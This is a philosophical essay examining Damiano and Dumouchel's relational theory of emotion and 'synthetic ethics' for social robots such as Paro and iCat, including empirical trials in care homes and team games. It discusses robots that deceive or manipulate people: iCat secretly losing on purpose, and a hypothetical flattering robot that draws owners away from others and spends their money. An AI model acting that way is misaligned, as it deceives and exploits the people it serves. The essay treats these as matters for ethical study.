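What we conclude about a robot depends on our theory of emotion. If an emotion is an event inside an individual, the relevant mechanism is whatever produces that event in a human or animal body. Paro and iCat contain nothing like it, so they have little or no organisational relevance. Researchers can still use them to study people's emotions, because they can draw people into emotional exchanges, but on this view the robots only imitate emotion.

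If emotions arise from affective coordination, the mechanism that produces them is an exchange in which each side's expressions change what the other is disposed to do. Many social robots reproduce part of this exchange. For example, iCat's expression changes how the girl feels about the game, and her reaction changes what iCat does next. Damiano and Dumouchel therefore credit such robots with partial relevance of both kinds.

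Damiano and Dumouchel conclude that social robots can be real partners in affective coordination, though much more limited ones than people or animals, because a robot has few expressions and can do few things. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2026), in *Leveraging systems and control theory for social robotics*, still count robots' limited social abilities as a major obstacle to keeping people engaged over long periods. But Damiano and Dumouchel regard a robot as a new kind of partner in a new kind of exchange, rather than an inferior substitute for a human partner. Damiano and Lehmann (2014) had already put forward this idea in *Towards Human-Robot Affective Co-evolution Overcoming Oppositions in Constructing Emotions and Empathy*.

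The argument relies heavily on locating the mechanism in an exchange of expressions, which an observer can see. A robot that reproduces the behaviour of an emotional partner has therefore already reproduced most of the mechanism. This means the tests of behaviour and mechanism don't give independent evidence, unlike in the case of a cell, whose chemistry an observer can't see from its behaviour.

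The coordination is also one-sided. It is supposed to determine whom we want to play with, but iCat plays with any child who sits down in front of it. The robot can change how it plays, but it can't come to dislike a child and refuse to play. Damiano and Dumouchel partly allow for this, since they say that only some robots' own dispositions change. "Limited partner" seems a fair description of iCat, as long as we remember that only the child could become unwilling to play.

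### Emotions without company

The most obvious objection is that people have emotions when they are alone. DeLancey says that, far from any other human, he could be terrified by a flood, delighted by a shiny rock or angry at a cow that tramples his flowers. Baron adds that even people who grew up without social contact have emotional states.

Damiano and Dumouchel can reply that affective coordination doesn't stop when the other person leaves the room. A woman who broods at home about a quarrel is still working out how she stands with her friend, and her feelings that evening will affect how she greets the friend the next day. This is plausible for many solitary emotions, including some that are not about a person. For example, someone who mourns a fallen tree may be missing the people who used to sit under it.

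The reply doesn't work for the flood, because a man running from rising water isn't settling his disposition towards anybody. If his terror counted as coordination because it prepares him to call for help, almost any bodily state would count, and the theory would no longer be very informative.

DeLancey also describes two men, Tom and Steve, each alone and unaware that anyone is watching. An observer sees that Tom is angry and Steve is happy, and decides to approach Steve. The observer has used the men's emotions to plan an interaction that has not yet begun. If emotions existed only in relations between agents, Tom and Steve would have had none to observe. DeLancey concludes that Damiano and Dumouchel have the explanation backwards, and that emotions help people coordinate because they are, in the first place, states of individuals.

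Damiano and Dumouchel could appeal to their remark about everyday language and deny that terror at a flood is an emotion in their sense. That would be consistent, but it would leave the man's terror unexplained. Physicists were justified in departing from common sense because they could explain what people had already noticed, such as that stones fall. I think the objection defeats relational theory as an account of all emotion, but not the narrower claim that people settle many of their attitudes to each other through exchanges of expression.

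### Feigned feelings

People also pretend to have emotions. In *Living with Robots*, Damiano and Dumouchel ask why the inner side of an emotion should count as true and the outer side as false, and say that nobody seems to have asked this. DeLancey replies that the question must be as old as humanity, and quotes Hamlet's line that a man may smile and be a villain. He adds that we even pay some people to fake emotions.

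Damiano and Dumouchel have a partial answer in the idea that sincerity is consistency. If a salesman is warm only until his customer says no, his warmth was false because it didn't fit what he did next, and she can discover this without looking inside him. DeLancey partly agrees. He says we recognise feigned emotion by its inconsistency with what a person feels and with what she does at most other times. Stacey, the telephone sales program that pretends to drop the phone, also counts as insincere under this theory. Its embarrassed laugh sounds genuine once, but the laugh is the same every day, however often DeLancey hangs up, so nothing he does affects it.

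A more skilful pretender is harder for the theory to explain. A nurse might despise a patient for ten years and never let it show, even when nobody could have caught her. Her kindness is perfectly consistent, so by the theory it is sincere. Most people would say that the patient has had excellent care but is mistaken about his nurse. Damiano and Dumouchel could accept that her kindness is sincere, but they would then need another way to describe what he is mistaken about. Their theory is a good account of how people detect pretence but a rather poor one of what pretence is. A robot may be more consistent than any nurse, so the theory can't by itself refute the charge that robots deceive people.

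DeLancey makes a related objection to Damiano and Dumouchel's claim that I need not identify your anger before responding to it. They say I might respond with fear, shame, anger or laughter, and none of these would be a false answer. DeLancey agrees that they aren't false, but only because they aren't answers. If Steve is afraid because Tom is angry, DeLancey argues, Steve must have registered Tom's anger, perhaps unconsciously, and it makes sense to ask whether he got it right. Damiano and Dumouchel cite mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person expresses an emotion and when that person sees someone else express it. DeLancey thinks this evidence counts against their view, because it assumes that one person has an emotion and another picks it up.

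The iCat experiments favour DeLancey here. iCat's software estimates the child's state before it chooses an expression, and people trusted the robot less when its reaction did not suit the situation. Recognising emotion is at least one way to sustain emotional coordination, even if people sometimes coordinate without it.

### The stuffed toy

DeLancey's most entertaining argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which derives an absurd conclusion from an opponent's claims. It goes roughly like this:

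1. A dog's capacity for emotion is enough for us to owe it some moral respect.
2. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, having an emotion is just being one of the participants in an emotional relation.
3. They also say that living with emotional robots will be more or less like our relationships with pets, or like a child's with a stuffed toy.
4. A stuffed toy can therefore be a participant in an emotional relation.
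5. So we owe the stuffed toy some moral respect.

The weak step is from 3 to 4. The sentence in the book compares what the human experiences in each case, and a child's experience with a toy can resemble her experience with a dog even if the toy contributes nothing. In their 2020 paper, Damiano and Dumouchel class stuffed toys with comfort food as "emotional regulators". A child may feel better after hugging a teddy bear, but the bear doesn't then do anything differently, so there is no loop.

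This lets them avoid the conclusion that we owe moral respect to a teddy bear, but iCat, a chess program with a face, does respond. If we replace the toy with iCat, the same argument implies that we owe iCat moral respect.

Damiano and Dumouchel could avoid this *reductio* by rejecting the first premise on the reading their theory requires. The dog deserves respect because it can suffer, and being a partner in affective coordination is not the same as being able to suffer. DeLancey would welcome the first claim, since he thinks only sentient or living beings deserve moral respect. The theory would then survive, but it would not support the idea that anyone can wrong a robot. Damiano and Dumouchel don't seem entirely comfortable with such a modest result, because they criticise opponents who would have to regard violence against a robot as merely simulated.

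### Building up from individuals

I think Baron's criticism is more damaging. He grants that people who build social robots may need to consider all the participants together and concentrate on how they interact. But it doesn't follow that the interaction produces thoughts and feelings, since separate individuals who think and feel might equally produce the interaction. Damiano and Dumouchel appeal to psychology and neurology to show that emotions are social, but, as Baron notes, neurons are inside individual skulls, and neuroscientists have learnt a great deal about social life by studying them there.

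The comparison with "taller than" helps Baron. Although John needs Louise in order to be taller than her, he can be 180 centimetres tall whether or not she exists. Their two heights determine who is taller, and the relation adds nothing more. If sadness were relational in this way, each person would have some state of her own, like a height, and the relation would follow from the two states.

Damiano and Dumouchel need a closer kind of dependence, in which the exchange itself changes the participants. They do describe each person's attitude shifting in response to the other's, which is dependence of this kind. A tug of war would have been a better comparison, because how hard each side pulls depends on how hard the other pulls. But Baron could accept that too, because a tug of war still consists of people with muscles, and we would explain it by what each of them does in response to the others.

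He also warns against generalising from Paro. The seal appears to enjoy life only while somebody plays with it, so it is an ideal illustration of the relational theory but a poor guide to creatures that have a life when nobody is with them. A more complex robot might also have states of its own when alone, which would make it a poor illustration of the theory.

So the theory doesn't show that emotions are only relations. It is more useful as advice to engineers, who can build and test an affective loop without deciding what emotions are. Someone who accepts all of DeLancey's and Baron's objections can still ask whether iCat and a child affect each other's behaviour and whether this is good for the child, and much of synthetic ethics depends only on questions like these.

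### A partner with no world

Dumouchel's recent remarks are blunter than the joint papers. In the 2025 interview, he said that robots don't have emotions, that they can simulate empathy but don't experience it, and that engineers can program their reactions to people's emotional cues. He also said that neither empathy nor emotions "as commonly defined" truly exist, so this is less of a concession to DeLancey than it sounds. It is odd, though, to deny robots something he thinks nobody has. In the 2020 paper, he and Damiano already thought that robots probably can't have emotions in the ordinary sense of private inner events, so his position has not changed much.

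He does point to a real difference between robots and people. If you feel for your children and someone hurts them, you get angry with that person. Human empathy is connected to emotions towards other people, and these can conflict. A robot's simulated empathy lacks these connections. iCat might console a girl whose brother has teased her, but it would be just as nice to the brother.

Paro is further isolated because it has no interest in objects. People usually deal with each other through something else, such as a meal, a job or, as Dumouchel observed, an interview. Paro has no world of its own in which to share such things, so a person's relationship with it is only about the two of them. In *Of Objects and Affect*, Dumouchel (2017) calls this "pure sociality".

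Dumouchel finds pure sociality among humans mainly in violence and passionate love, and he doesn't recommend it. He draws on René Girard, a cultural theorist who held that people learn what to desire by imitating each other. Two rivals may begin by wanting the same thing and become so obsessed with each other that they forget what it was. Dumouchel fears that a relationship focused on nothing outside itself tends toward this kind of obsession.

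The comparison seems overdrawn for Paro, because rivals and lovers provoke each other and the seal can't return anyone's obsession. A nursing home resident who strokes it for half an hour is hardly obsessed. But she might stop paying attention to other things, and Paro will never draw her attention back to them the way a dog does when it wants to go out. Nor can Paro join her in paying attention to something else. In a group session the problem may disappear, because the residents can talk to each other about Paro.

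Dumouchel's remedy is to give the robot an objective it can pursue with the person. He recalls that Shibata, Paro's inventor, once said he wanted to build a robot with no purpose, and thinks Paro may have gone too far in that direction. Kaspar's sessions with autistic children, by contrast, have specific aims. Robots also help stroke patients practise moving, and some patients respond better to a robot than to a human trainer.

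Dumouchel takes as a model for such work the "joint cognitive systems" of the engineers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, in which a person and a machine do a task together, as a surgeon does with a computer system during an operation. Each must have access to the information the other has. The person must also be able to understand why the machine gives a particular answer, what it will do next and how to stop it.

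iCat comes close to having a shared task, although Leite and colleagues did not design it with Dumouchel's worry in mind. It and the child both attend to the chessboard, and because iCat has no arms, the child has to move its pieces for it. But the children could not always tell what it was trying to do. When it played badly on purpose to help them, they tended to take this for a mistake, and one child recalled capturing its queen and added, "I didn't understand why!" The programmers could have made iCat explain itself, though a child who knows that the robot is letting her win may not enjoy winning.

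## The method of synthetic ethics

Damiano and Dumouchel intend synthetic ethics for questions like whether iCat, the chess-playing robot, should tell a child when it is losing on purpose. Someone who puts honesty first would say it should, but someone who cares mostly about the child's enjoyment might disagree. Damiano and Dumouchel would want to build both versions of the robot and observe the results.

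### A cycle of building and watching

They don't give a numbered procedure, but their papers imply a cycle. For iCat, it might go like this:

1. Choose a concrete project. The subject is a chess robot for eight-year-olds at one school, and not "robots and children".
2. Build a robot that embodies a hypothesis about the relation. One iCat might keep quiet about its deliberate blunders, on the hypothesis that a beginner needs to believe in her win. Another might admit to them after the game, on the hypothesis that she will trust an opponent who is open with her.
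3. Let children play against both.
4. Study what the children do and what they consider fair. A girl might sulk when iCat confesses, or she might go home and let her little brother win at draughts.
5. Revise the robot, write a guideline for this case and start again. The guideline might be that iCat can go easy on beginners if it says so before the game.

The cycle produces rules, but controlling robots by rules is not its central aim. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) attribute that aim to utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, and to deontologists, who judge them by duties. The rule about beginners is as much for the programmers and the teacher as for iCat, which doesn't need to understand why the rule is good. A chess club for teenagers might need a different rule.

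### What the method borrows

The cycle's first source is the synthetic method, which researchers have applied to animals as well as to cells. *Living with Robots, by Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives examples from artificial ethology, in which researchers use robots to test theories about animals. Some have studied how lobsters find mates by smell, and others how crickets recognise the calls of their own species. They build one suspected mechanism into a robot rather than reproducing the whole animal. If the robot succeeds and fails in the same circumstances as the animal, the animal may well use that mechanism too.

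On a page for the Social Trends Institute, Damiano and Dumouchel write that a social robot expresses hypotheses about human emotion and social life, and that introducing it into a social setting is equivalent to a scientific experiment. Paro's design, for example, is based partly on the guess that people will look after something that cries and responds to stroking, even if it never speaks.

Building a robot can raise ethical questions that a philosopher who only imagined one might miss. Dumouchel (2021), in *Synthetic epistemology and ontology*, argues that builders do more than apply what theorists already know. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, was working with a device for studying cathode rays when he realised that it was producing something quite different, which he called X-rays because he didn't know what they were. A model is always an imperfect copy, and Dumouchel regards this as an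 advantage, because a model can reveal things that nobody put into it. He calls this "disciplined serendipity". A care home might install a robot to remind residents to take their pills, and find that they have begun to cover for each other when someone skips a dose. The home would then have to decide whether the robot should report them, a question nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

Dumouchel concludes that ethical questions arise before a finished technology leaves the laboratory, because synthetic ethics mixes research and application from the start. If putting a robot in a nursing home is an experiment, then the residents are its subjects, and researchers should protect them as they would any other experimental subjects. Dumouchel and Damiano do not dwell on this consequence, but synthetic ethics would often involve testing robots on children and people with dementia, whose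 informed consent is especially hard to get.

The method also draws on Aristotle, who observed that young people can be good at geometry without having practical wisdom, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations and takes experience. A nurse who has it can tell that a joke that cheered up one patient would humiliate the next. No earlier generation lived with social robots, so nobody has much experience with them. The cycle of building and watching is a way to gain this experience.

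### What it is for

Damiano and Dumouchel hope that social robots will help people understand themselves and grow morally. To support self-understanding, researchers would study how people's ethical choices and values change when they interact with a robot. For example, a father who is always polite to his daughter's teacher might snap at a slow robot tutor, and he could learn something about himself from a recording of the session.

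Moral growth means using such knowledge to change. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, Damiano and Dumouchel ask whether social robots could change patterns of human behaviour for the better. For example, if the tutor paused whenever the father interrupted his daughter, the father might notice how often he does it. In 2020 they described the two aims as a circuit, in which people learn about themselves by interacting with robots and change as a result. Only experiments can show whether any robot has made anyone a better person. The father might also object that he bought the robot to teach maths and never agreed to let it try to change his behaviour.

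Damiano and Dumouchel also demand that designers make social robots "social connectors", which strengthen people's relationships with each other instead of offering an escape from them. The robots should help people with special needs to have supportive relationships. Turkle fears that families and institutions will leave the care of such people to machines and so shut them out of social life. Damiano and Dumouchel agree that this is a danger, but treat it as a problem for designers to solve rather than a reason to give up on the robots. They therefore want ethicists to be involved from the first idea for a robot through its design, construction and testing.

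Damiano and Dumouchel argue for working with engineers partly on tactical grounds. Projects that need ethical approval typically aim to build robot therapists, trainers and caregivers. An ethicist who rejects all social robots can block these projects but can't improve them. Damiano and Dumouchel expect roboticists to ignore such an ethicist where possible and to write their own guidelines that mostly reflect common prejudices and economic interests.

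Damiano and Dumouchel developed synthetic ethics for robots with bodies, but others have since extended it to chatbots. *Etica sintetica e nuove identità artificiali* (2024) proposes a synthetic ethics for conversational AI and treats emotional manipulation and the loss of human autonomy as the main risks of this technology. It also recommends that philosophers and engineers talk to each other from early in development.

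### Two robots that fake feelings

Damiano and Dumouchel's two test cases are a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills and a sex robot with a "rape option", a setting in which it resists its user. The children's robot simulates interest in the child and the sex robot simulates unwillingness, so a critic who objects only to the pretence has to treat them alike.

The charge of fakery may even help the manufacturer of the sex robot, who can reply that if the robot's suffering is only simulated, so is the violence. Damiano and Dumouchel imagine him asking, "What's wrong with it, it does not hurt anyone?" A critic who insists that nothing between a person and a robot is real will find this hard to answer. The charge is therefore too lenient on the sex robot, as well as too harsh on the robot for autistic children.

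Synthetic ethics separates the cases by asking how each robot affects the way its user deals with other people. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, an autistic child has trouble with some parts of the mechanism by which people coordinate socially, but other parts still work, including the readiness to treat a moving, responsive thing as a partner. The robot uses these working parts to help with the others. An ethicist would then ask further questions, such as what would make the child's relationship with the robot genuine and what precautions the therapist should take. A robot could still fail on these points, for instance if the child practised greeting it for months but never greeted his classmates. The sex robot, by contrast, encourages rape and makes it seem banal.

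This does separate them, but I don't think the argument is quite fair to the critics. Someone can call two things wrong without calling them equally wrong, or wrong in only one way. Turkle could say that both robots deceive and that the second also teaches cruelty.

It is also unclear how much Damiano and Dumouchel's theory of emotion contributes here. They distinguish the cases by pointing out that one project aims to empower vulnerable people while the other encourages rape. A utilitarian could make the same distinction without the concept of affective coordination. The theory's more modest contribution is a reason to think that what people do with robots affects how they deal with each other, because both involve the same mechanism of coordination.

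### Whether there is a victim

Damiano and Dumouchel go further in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*. They argue that the rape option does not let anyone simulate rape, because "raping a robot is still rape". Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People tend to perceive social robots as a new kind of agent with whom they can have social relationships.
2. What a user does to a sex robot therefore takes place in a social setting, though one that includes both humans and robots.
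3. To force sex on an agent in a social setting is to violate that agent, and this is rape.
4. So a user who forces sex on the robot commits rape, even though the robot doesn't react as a human would.

Rape is wrong above all because of what it does to the victim, whose will the rapist overrides. The sex robot has no will, and its resistance is a setting that the user has switched on. DeLancey says that we could delete every copy of Stacey, the telephone sales program, without harming it, because it can't be harmed. If the same is true of the sex robot, the alleged rape has no victim.

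The argument depends on what "agent" means. In Damiano and Dumouchel's account of anthropomorphism, even a car that breaks down counts as an agent, and in that sense a sex robot may well be one too. But nobody can violate a car, and their conclusion requires an agent that can be wronged. A robot doesn't become such an agent just because people perceive it as a social partner. People who posted about AIBO in online forums often described a social rapport with it but seldom thought it had rights.

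The claim would also apply to every use of a sex robot, though Damiano and Dumouchel object only to the option. Software that can't refuse can't consent either, so if someone could rape a sex robot, its user would do so every time, whether the option was on or off. Damiano and Dumouchel worry that such robots make rape banal, but using the same word for an assault on a woman and the use of a machine might also make it banal.

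But an act can be wrong without wronging the thing it is done to. A man who uses the option takes pleasure in ignoring a refusal, and he does so repeatedly. Aristotle held that people acquire their characters by practice, as builders learn by building, so he could easily have criticised this even if the man never touched a human being. The company that sells the robot also does wrong by presenting rape as a product feature, like a choice of hair colour, and women can reasonably take that as an insult.

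Damiano and Dumouchel make a more defensible point in 2020, when they say that the charge of fakery encourages users to see their own actions as unreal and without consequences, and keeps ethicists from studying how robots influence human conduct. This argument doesn't assume that the robot can be harmed, but it does need evidence about how such robots affect their users, because a person might keep what he does with a robot separate from the rest of his life.

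### A protocol for older people

In *Social Robotics and Synthetic Ethics*, Rajaonah and Zio (2022) make the clearest attempt to turn synthetic ethics into a research procedure. They propose a study of older people and social robots because, they argue, ageing societies could use robots to help caregivers, but only if the robots are ethical.

The approach combines synthetic ethics with an existing model of "intrinsically moral" robots and with the biologist Francisco Varela's idea of ethical know-how. Varela thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to moral reasoning. For example, when an old man stumbles on the stairs, the person next to him grabs his arm without thinking about a principle. Varela saw most ethical behaviour as a skill of this sort, which people learn through practice, as they learn to drive or hold a conversation.

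Researchers following the protocol would observe, without joining in, how older people interact with a robot, and would also use group discussions and questionnaires. Combining these methods is sensible because the children who met AIBO showed that people's answers can be a poor guide to their behaviour. The researchers would try to find out how the interactions could produce ethical expertise "on both sides". For example, a woman might learn that she can tell the robot to go away without feeling guilty, and the robot might learn not to approach her while she is on the phone.

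It is harder to say what would count as expertise in the robot. If it just learns not to approach people who are on the phone, a sceptic would call this useful habit good product design. Varela thought that much human goodness consists of well-trained habits, which makes the robot's habit harder to dismiss. But humans can also notice when a habit is wrong for the occasion, such as when the woman on the phone is having a stroke.

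Rajaonah and Zio do not appear to have published results from such a study. No one else seems to have taken a robot through the whole cycle under the name of synthetic ethics either, so whether the method works is still largely a matter of argument.

### Coffee instead of water

A related approach, Integrative Social Robotics, has been at least partly tried. The philosopher Johanna Seibt proposed it to escape what she calls a triple gridlock. Nobody has a good enough theory of what happens between people and social robots to evaluate the robots properly, and without evaluations governments can't regulate them responsibly. Developing the theory would require long-term studies, which existing regulations prohibit.

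Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, describe five principles for developing robots under these conditions:

1. Developers should think of their product as an interaction between people and a robot, and not as the robot.
2. Experts from every relevant discipline should take part from beginning to end.
3. The team should describe each interaction from the perspectives of both participants and of the wider society.
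4. The team should keep adjusting the interaction to its context, using frequent feedback.
5. Values come first, and "social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do".

They call the last rule the non-replacement maxim. A rescue robot that enters a collapsing building would satisfy it.

Fischer and colleagues tried a "light" version of the approach on SMOOTH, a project to develop a robot for the Ølby elderly care centre in the Danish municipality of Køge. The robot's initial tasks were to carry laundry and rubbish, guide residents around the building, and offer them water, because old people can lose their sense of thirst and become dehydrated.

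Then an observer spent 24 hours at the centre. Each unit had only five or six residents, with two carers on each day shift and one at night. The carers knew what each resident liked to drink, when and from which container. None of the residents drank water, and few could have drunk from a plain glass. Dehydration was a problem in German care homes, but apparently not at Ølby. The team did notice that residents tended to go to their rooms between meals, so they gave the robot the job of serving coffee in the common room to encourage people to stay and talk.

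This is close to what Damiano and Dumouchel have in mind. The team found that its hypothesis about what residents needed was wrong, and ended up designing a social connector. But the residents hadn't yet lived with the robot, so the team was learning from the care home rather than from how residents and robot interacted. The team also didn't need the five principles to make the change, which came from ordinary user-centred design, in which developers observe and consult the people who will use a product.

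Fischer and colleagues applied the principles afterwards. Experts in fields such as ethics, psychiatry, sociology and design commented on the plans at a workshop in Vienna in 2018 and later in writing. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno warned against treating care as a list of separate tasks. When a carer lifts a patient, for example, the patient has to trust her, and because of that trust he may later take his medicine and be honest about his symptoms. If a robot walks a resident to lunch, the carer might save ten minutes, but the resident might trust her less.

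The designer Majken Kirkegaard Rasmussen noticed that the robot's drinks tray, which was at the front in an early sketch, had moved to the back in the later design, so the robot would turn its back on the people it was serving. The team had moved the tray because at the front it would partly block the laser scanner that the robot uses to find its way, and a second scanner would cost about 5,000 euros. In trying to save money on a sensor, the team had also made a decision about the robot's manners. This is a good argument for involving designers like Rasmussen early, since a tray is easier to move in a sketch than in a finished robot.

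The trial is limited evidence for the approach. Seibt and the invited experts helped write it up, so they were partly assessing their own contribution. The sociologist Astrid Weiss also pointed out that the first principle is mainly a criticism of projects that start from the technology, and that SMOOTH and several other recent projects had already started from people's needs.

### Where the standards come from

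Researchers who observe people living with robots can learn what people do and come to accept, but not whether they ought to accept it. DeLancey predicts robots that constantly smile at and praise their owners, and persuade some of them to neglect other people and spend their money on the robots' upkeep. The owners might be delighted and report high satisfaction in questionnaires, and after a few years the arrangement might seem normal to everyone.

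Damiano and Dumouchel would not approve of these robots. In 2020 they said they wanted a "sustainable" social ecology of humans and robots, and an inquiry into the kinds of human flourishing that can come from it. Damiano kept the first aim in a later talk at the University of New South Wales, where, according to the university's *Towards Ethics for Human-Robot Co-evolution*, she discussed an ethics that would support a "socially sustainable diffusion" of social robots. But neither "sustainable" nor "flourishing" supplies a standard on its own. Some very unjust arrangements have been sustainable in the sense that they lasted for centuries. If the word also means that an arrangement is good for people, we still need to know what is good for people.

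"Flourishing" is Aristotle's word for a life that goes well, and he had a detailed theory of what such a life contains. He also said that virtue makes our aims right and practical wisdom finds the way to achieve them. A cunning man lacks practical wisdom, however good he is at getting what he wants, because his aims are bad. Damiano and Dumouchel use Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom without saying where the right aims come from.

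In practice, proponents of synthetic ethics start with aims and moral judgments that are reasonable but that nobody discovered by building robots. They ask how robots can strengthen the bonds between people rather than weaken them, which assumes that such bonds are good. They also condemned the rape option without needing to watch anyone use it.

They could reply that they never promised to start from nothing. They object to applying a finished set of rules to a new technology, but one can start with some values without having a complete set of rules. The philosopher John Rawls described how people can move back and forth between their principles and their judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. The cycle of synthetic ethics could supply new cases for this process, including some that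 nobody would have imagined.

At Ølby, for instance, the team cared about residents' health and company throughout, and learnt which of the two a robot could help with. Researchers can plausibly use synthetic ethics to discover intermediate rules of this kind, such as that a robot should serve coffee in the common room and not in the bedrooms, but I doubt they could use it to discover that loneliness is bad.

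Observation may also help by showing that people are dissatisfied. If the owners of DeLancey's flattering robots came to regret losing friends, a researcher could criticise the robots by the owners' own standards. But people often adapt what they want to what they can get. A resident whose family never visits might be grateful for a robot that says good morning, and never complain. Further observation wouldn't tell the researcher whether to accept her gratitude as a fair judgement of the robot or take it as a sign of how little she has come to expect.

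Other researchers are more explicit about bringing in standards from outside. *Does Humanness Matter* (2025), on sharing care work with social robots, combines ethical argument with interviews with 27 older people, 23 professional caregivers and 17 family caregivers in Switzerland. The interviews can show what a caregiver fears losing if a robot takes over part of her work, but ethical argument is needed to judge whether she is right to value it.

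Integrative Social Robotics offers a specific rule that critics can assess, its non-replacement maxim. Fischer and colleagues admit that the maxim is "far from clear-cut" and say that its purpose is to make developers discuss ethics from the outset. Much depends on what "cannot" means in the maxim. Carers are able to walk residents to lunch, for example, but whether they have time to walk all of them depends on how many carers the home employs.

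### Ethics and politics

Whether a municipality pays for another carer is a political question. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that people often frame problems with artificial systems as ethical, which hides the political stakes. He finds debates about whether robots should have rights "meaningless" because he thinks they let people avoid more pressing problems.

When Dumouchel was a student, many philosophers doubted that ethics could be a form of knowledge. Some held that calling something bad only meant that you didn't like it. Now there are ethics committees everywhere, and specialized fields of ethics for health, the environment and social robots. He complains that people in these fields assume they have ethical knowledge without asking whether such knowledge is possible. Their frameworks often contradict each other, and their discussions can exclude some people and impose norms that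 have no clear foundation.

His list includes the ethics of social robots, so the complaint seems to apply to his own proposal. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, he and Damiano promised that synthetic ethics would enrich our moral knowledge. He didn't withdraw the proposal in the interview, and he still recommended judging robots case by case and named Aristotle's prudence as the nearest thing to a "trick" for dealing with them. But he added that these discussions are fundamentally political, that philosophers can contribute to them like anyone else, and that nobody should claim a monopoly on the truth.

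One way to reconcile the two positions is to treat the guidelines that the cycle produces as proposals. Researchers who have watched residents with a robot can report how it affected them and suggest a guideline. The residents, their families, the staff and the people who pay would then argue about whether to adopt it. The SMOOTH team did some of this by holding workshops with residents and staff, and with key decision-makers in the local administration.

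Dumouchel gives another reason for arguing about design in political terms. He says a fully automatic machine takes power away from the workers who use it, whereas a machine that works well only with a competent person gives them more. Engineers can build either, so the choice is political and economic rather than technical. The laundry robot at Ølby could follow a carer from room to room and wait for her, or it could collect baskets from the corridor while she talks to a resident and makes the bed. The second version gives the carer more time, but a manager could use that time as a reason to employ fewer carers.

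This is awkward for a method that goes case by case. At Ølby, with two carers for half a dozen residents, the coffee robot adds some company for people who already get a lot of attention. In a home with one carer for twenty residents, the same robot might be the only company some of them have all morning. Researchers there could go through the whole cycle, find that the residents were less lonely with the robot than without it, and write a guideline recommending it. They would not have compared the robot with a second carer unless somebody had proposed that option before they started.

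## What companion robots do to the way people treat others

Damiano and Dumouchel predict that interacting with robots can change how people treat each other. A robot that works as a social connector should get people talking to each other, while one that makes cruelty seem normal should make its users harsher towards other people. Researchers have tested the first prediction in several ways but have hardly tested the second directly.

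### A robot that admits its mistakes

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 153 people, in 51 teams of three, played 30 rounds of a tablet game with Nao, the small humanoid robot. Every player had to lay a stretch of railway track, and the team succeeded only if all four finished. The researchers rigged the game so that each player, Nao included, failed twice, and the human players felt responsible for their failures.

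At the end of each round, Nao expressed vulnerability to some teams by admitting a mistake ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), telling a personal story or making a bad joke. To other teams it stated only facts, such as how many rounds they had completed, and to the rest it said nothing.

People talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game when the robot was vulnerable, 124 seconds when it was neutral and 120 when it was silent. Most of the extra talk was among the humans. Across all teams, the time they spent talking to each other rose from 83 minutes with the neutral robot to 178 with the vulnerable one, while talk directed at the robot rose from 10 minutes to 24. People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and fun, but not more supportive.

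This is good evidence that a robot's manner can affect how people deal with each other, because the teams differed only in what Nao said. But the effect occurred in a single session, with the robot present and mostly among strangers, and people who talk more do not necessarily treat each other better. Some of Nao's lines were also untrue, such as when it told its teammates that its soccer team had gone undefeated in 2014. Probably nobody believed this, so it was closer to a figure of speech than to a lie.

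A robot's kindness can also take the place of human kindness. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider contributed more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small signals, such as "mm-hm", that show someone is listening. Perhaps they felt that the robot was already giving the outsider enough support. Likewise, if a care-home robot asked after a shy resident every morning, her neighbours might feel less need to ask.

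### Paro switched on and switched off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, tested Paro with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, residents had the same sessions with a Paro that worked only as a plush toy because its robotic features were disabled. The other nine homes continued their usual care.

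A research assistant handed over the seal with a short script and left the resident to do as she liked with it. In earlier trials a person had led the sessions, so the benefits might have come from that person's company. The plush version had the same fur and face as the working robot, so any difference in effect between the two had to come from Paro's movements and sounds.

After ten weeks, residents looked at the working Paro a good deal more than at the plush one (an effect size of 0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it slightly more (0.29). Moyle and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in residents' pleasure, sadness, anxiety or agitation.

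The working Paro gave residents a little more pleasure than usual care did (0.20) and made them a little less agitated on video (0.12). Staff who rated the residents' agitation over the previous fortnight saw no difference, although many of them didn't fill in the forms properly. The plush version was not clearly better than usual care for pleasure or agitation. The working robot may therefore comfort people slightly better than the plush one, but the trial did not confirm this.

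The trial partly supports Damiano and Dumouchel's distinction between a stuffed toy and a robot that takes part in an affective loop, since residents paid more attention to a seal that reacted to them. It is much weaker evidence that the loop made them feel better. In the first week, residents showed clearly more pleasure with the working Paro than with the plush one (0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Much of the early pleasure probably came from novelty.

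In the first and fifth weeks, the Paro group showed more anger than the usual-care group. The researchers reviewed the videos and traced this to a few residents who got angry when, for example, Paro interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away.

The trial also measured whether residents used the seal to engage with other people, as a social connector should help them do. They did so no more with the working version than with the plush one. However, the sessions were for one resident at a time, so there may have been nobody nearby to show the seal to, and a group session might have gone differently. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with little money could use a soft toy instead, and that Paro should not replace time with staff.

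### Coordination without generosity

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 experiments that compare how people treat machines with how they treat each other, and combines the results of 146. In each experiment, people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that did the same job equally well. The agents included chatbots, virtual characters and robots, some of them operated by a hidden person.

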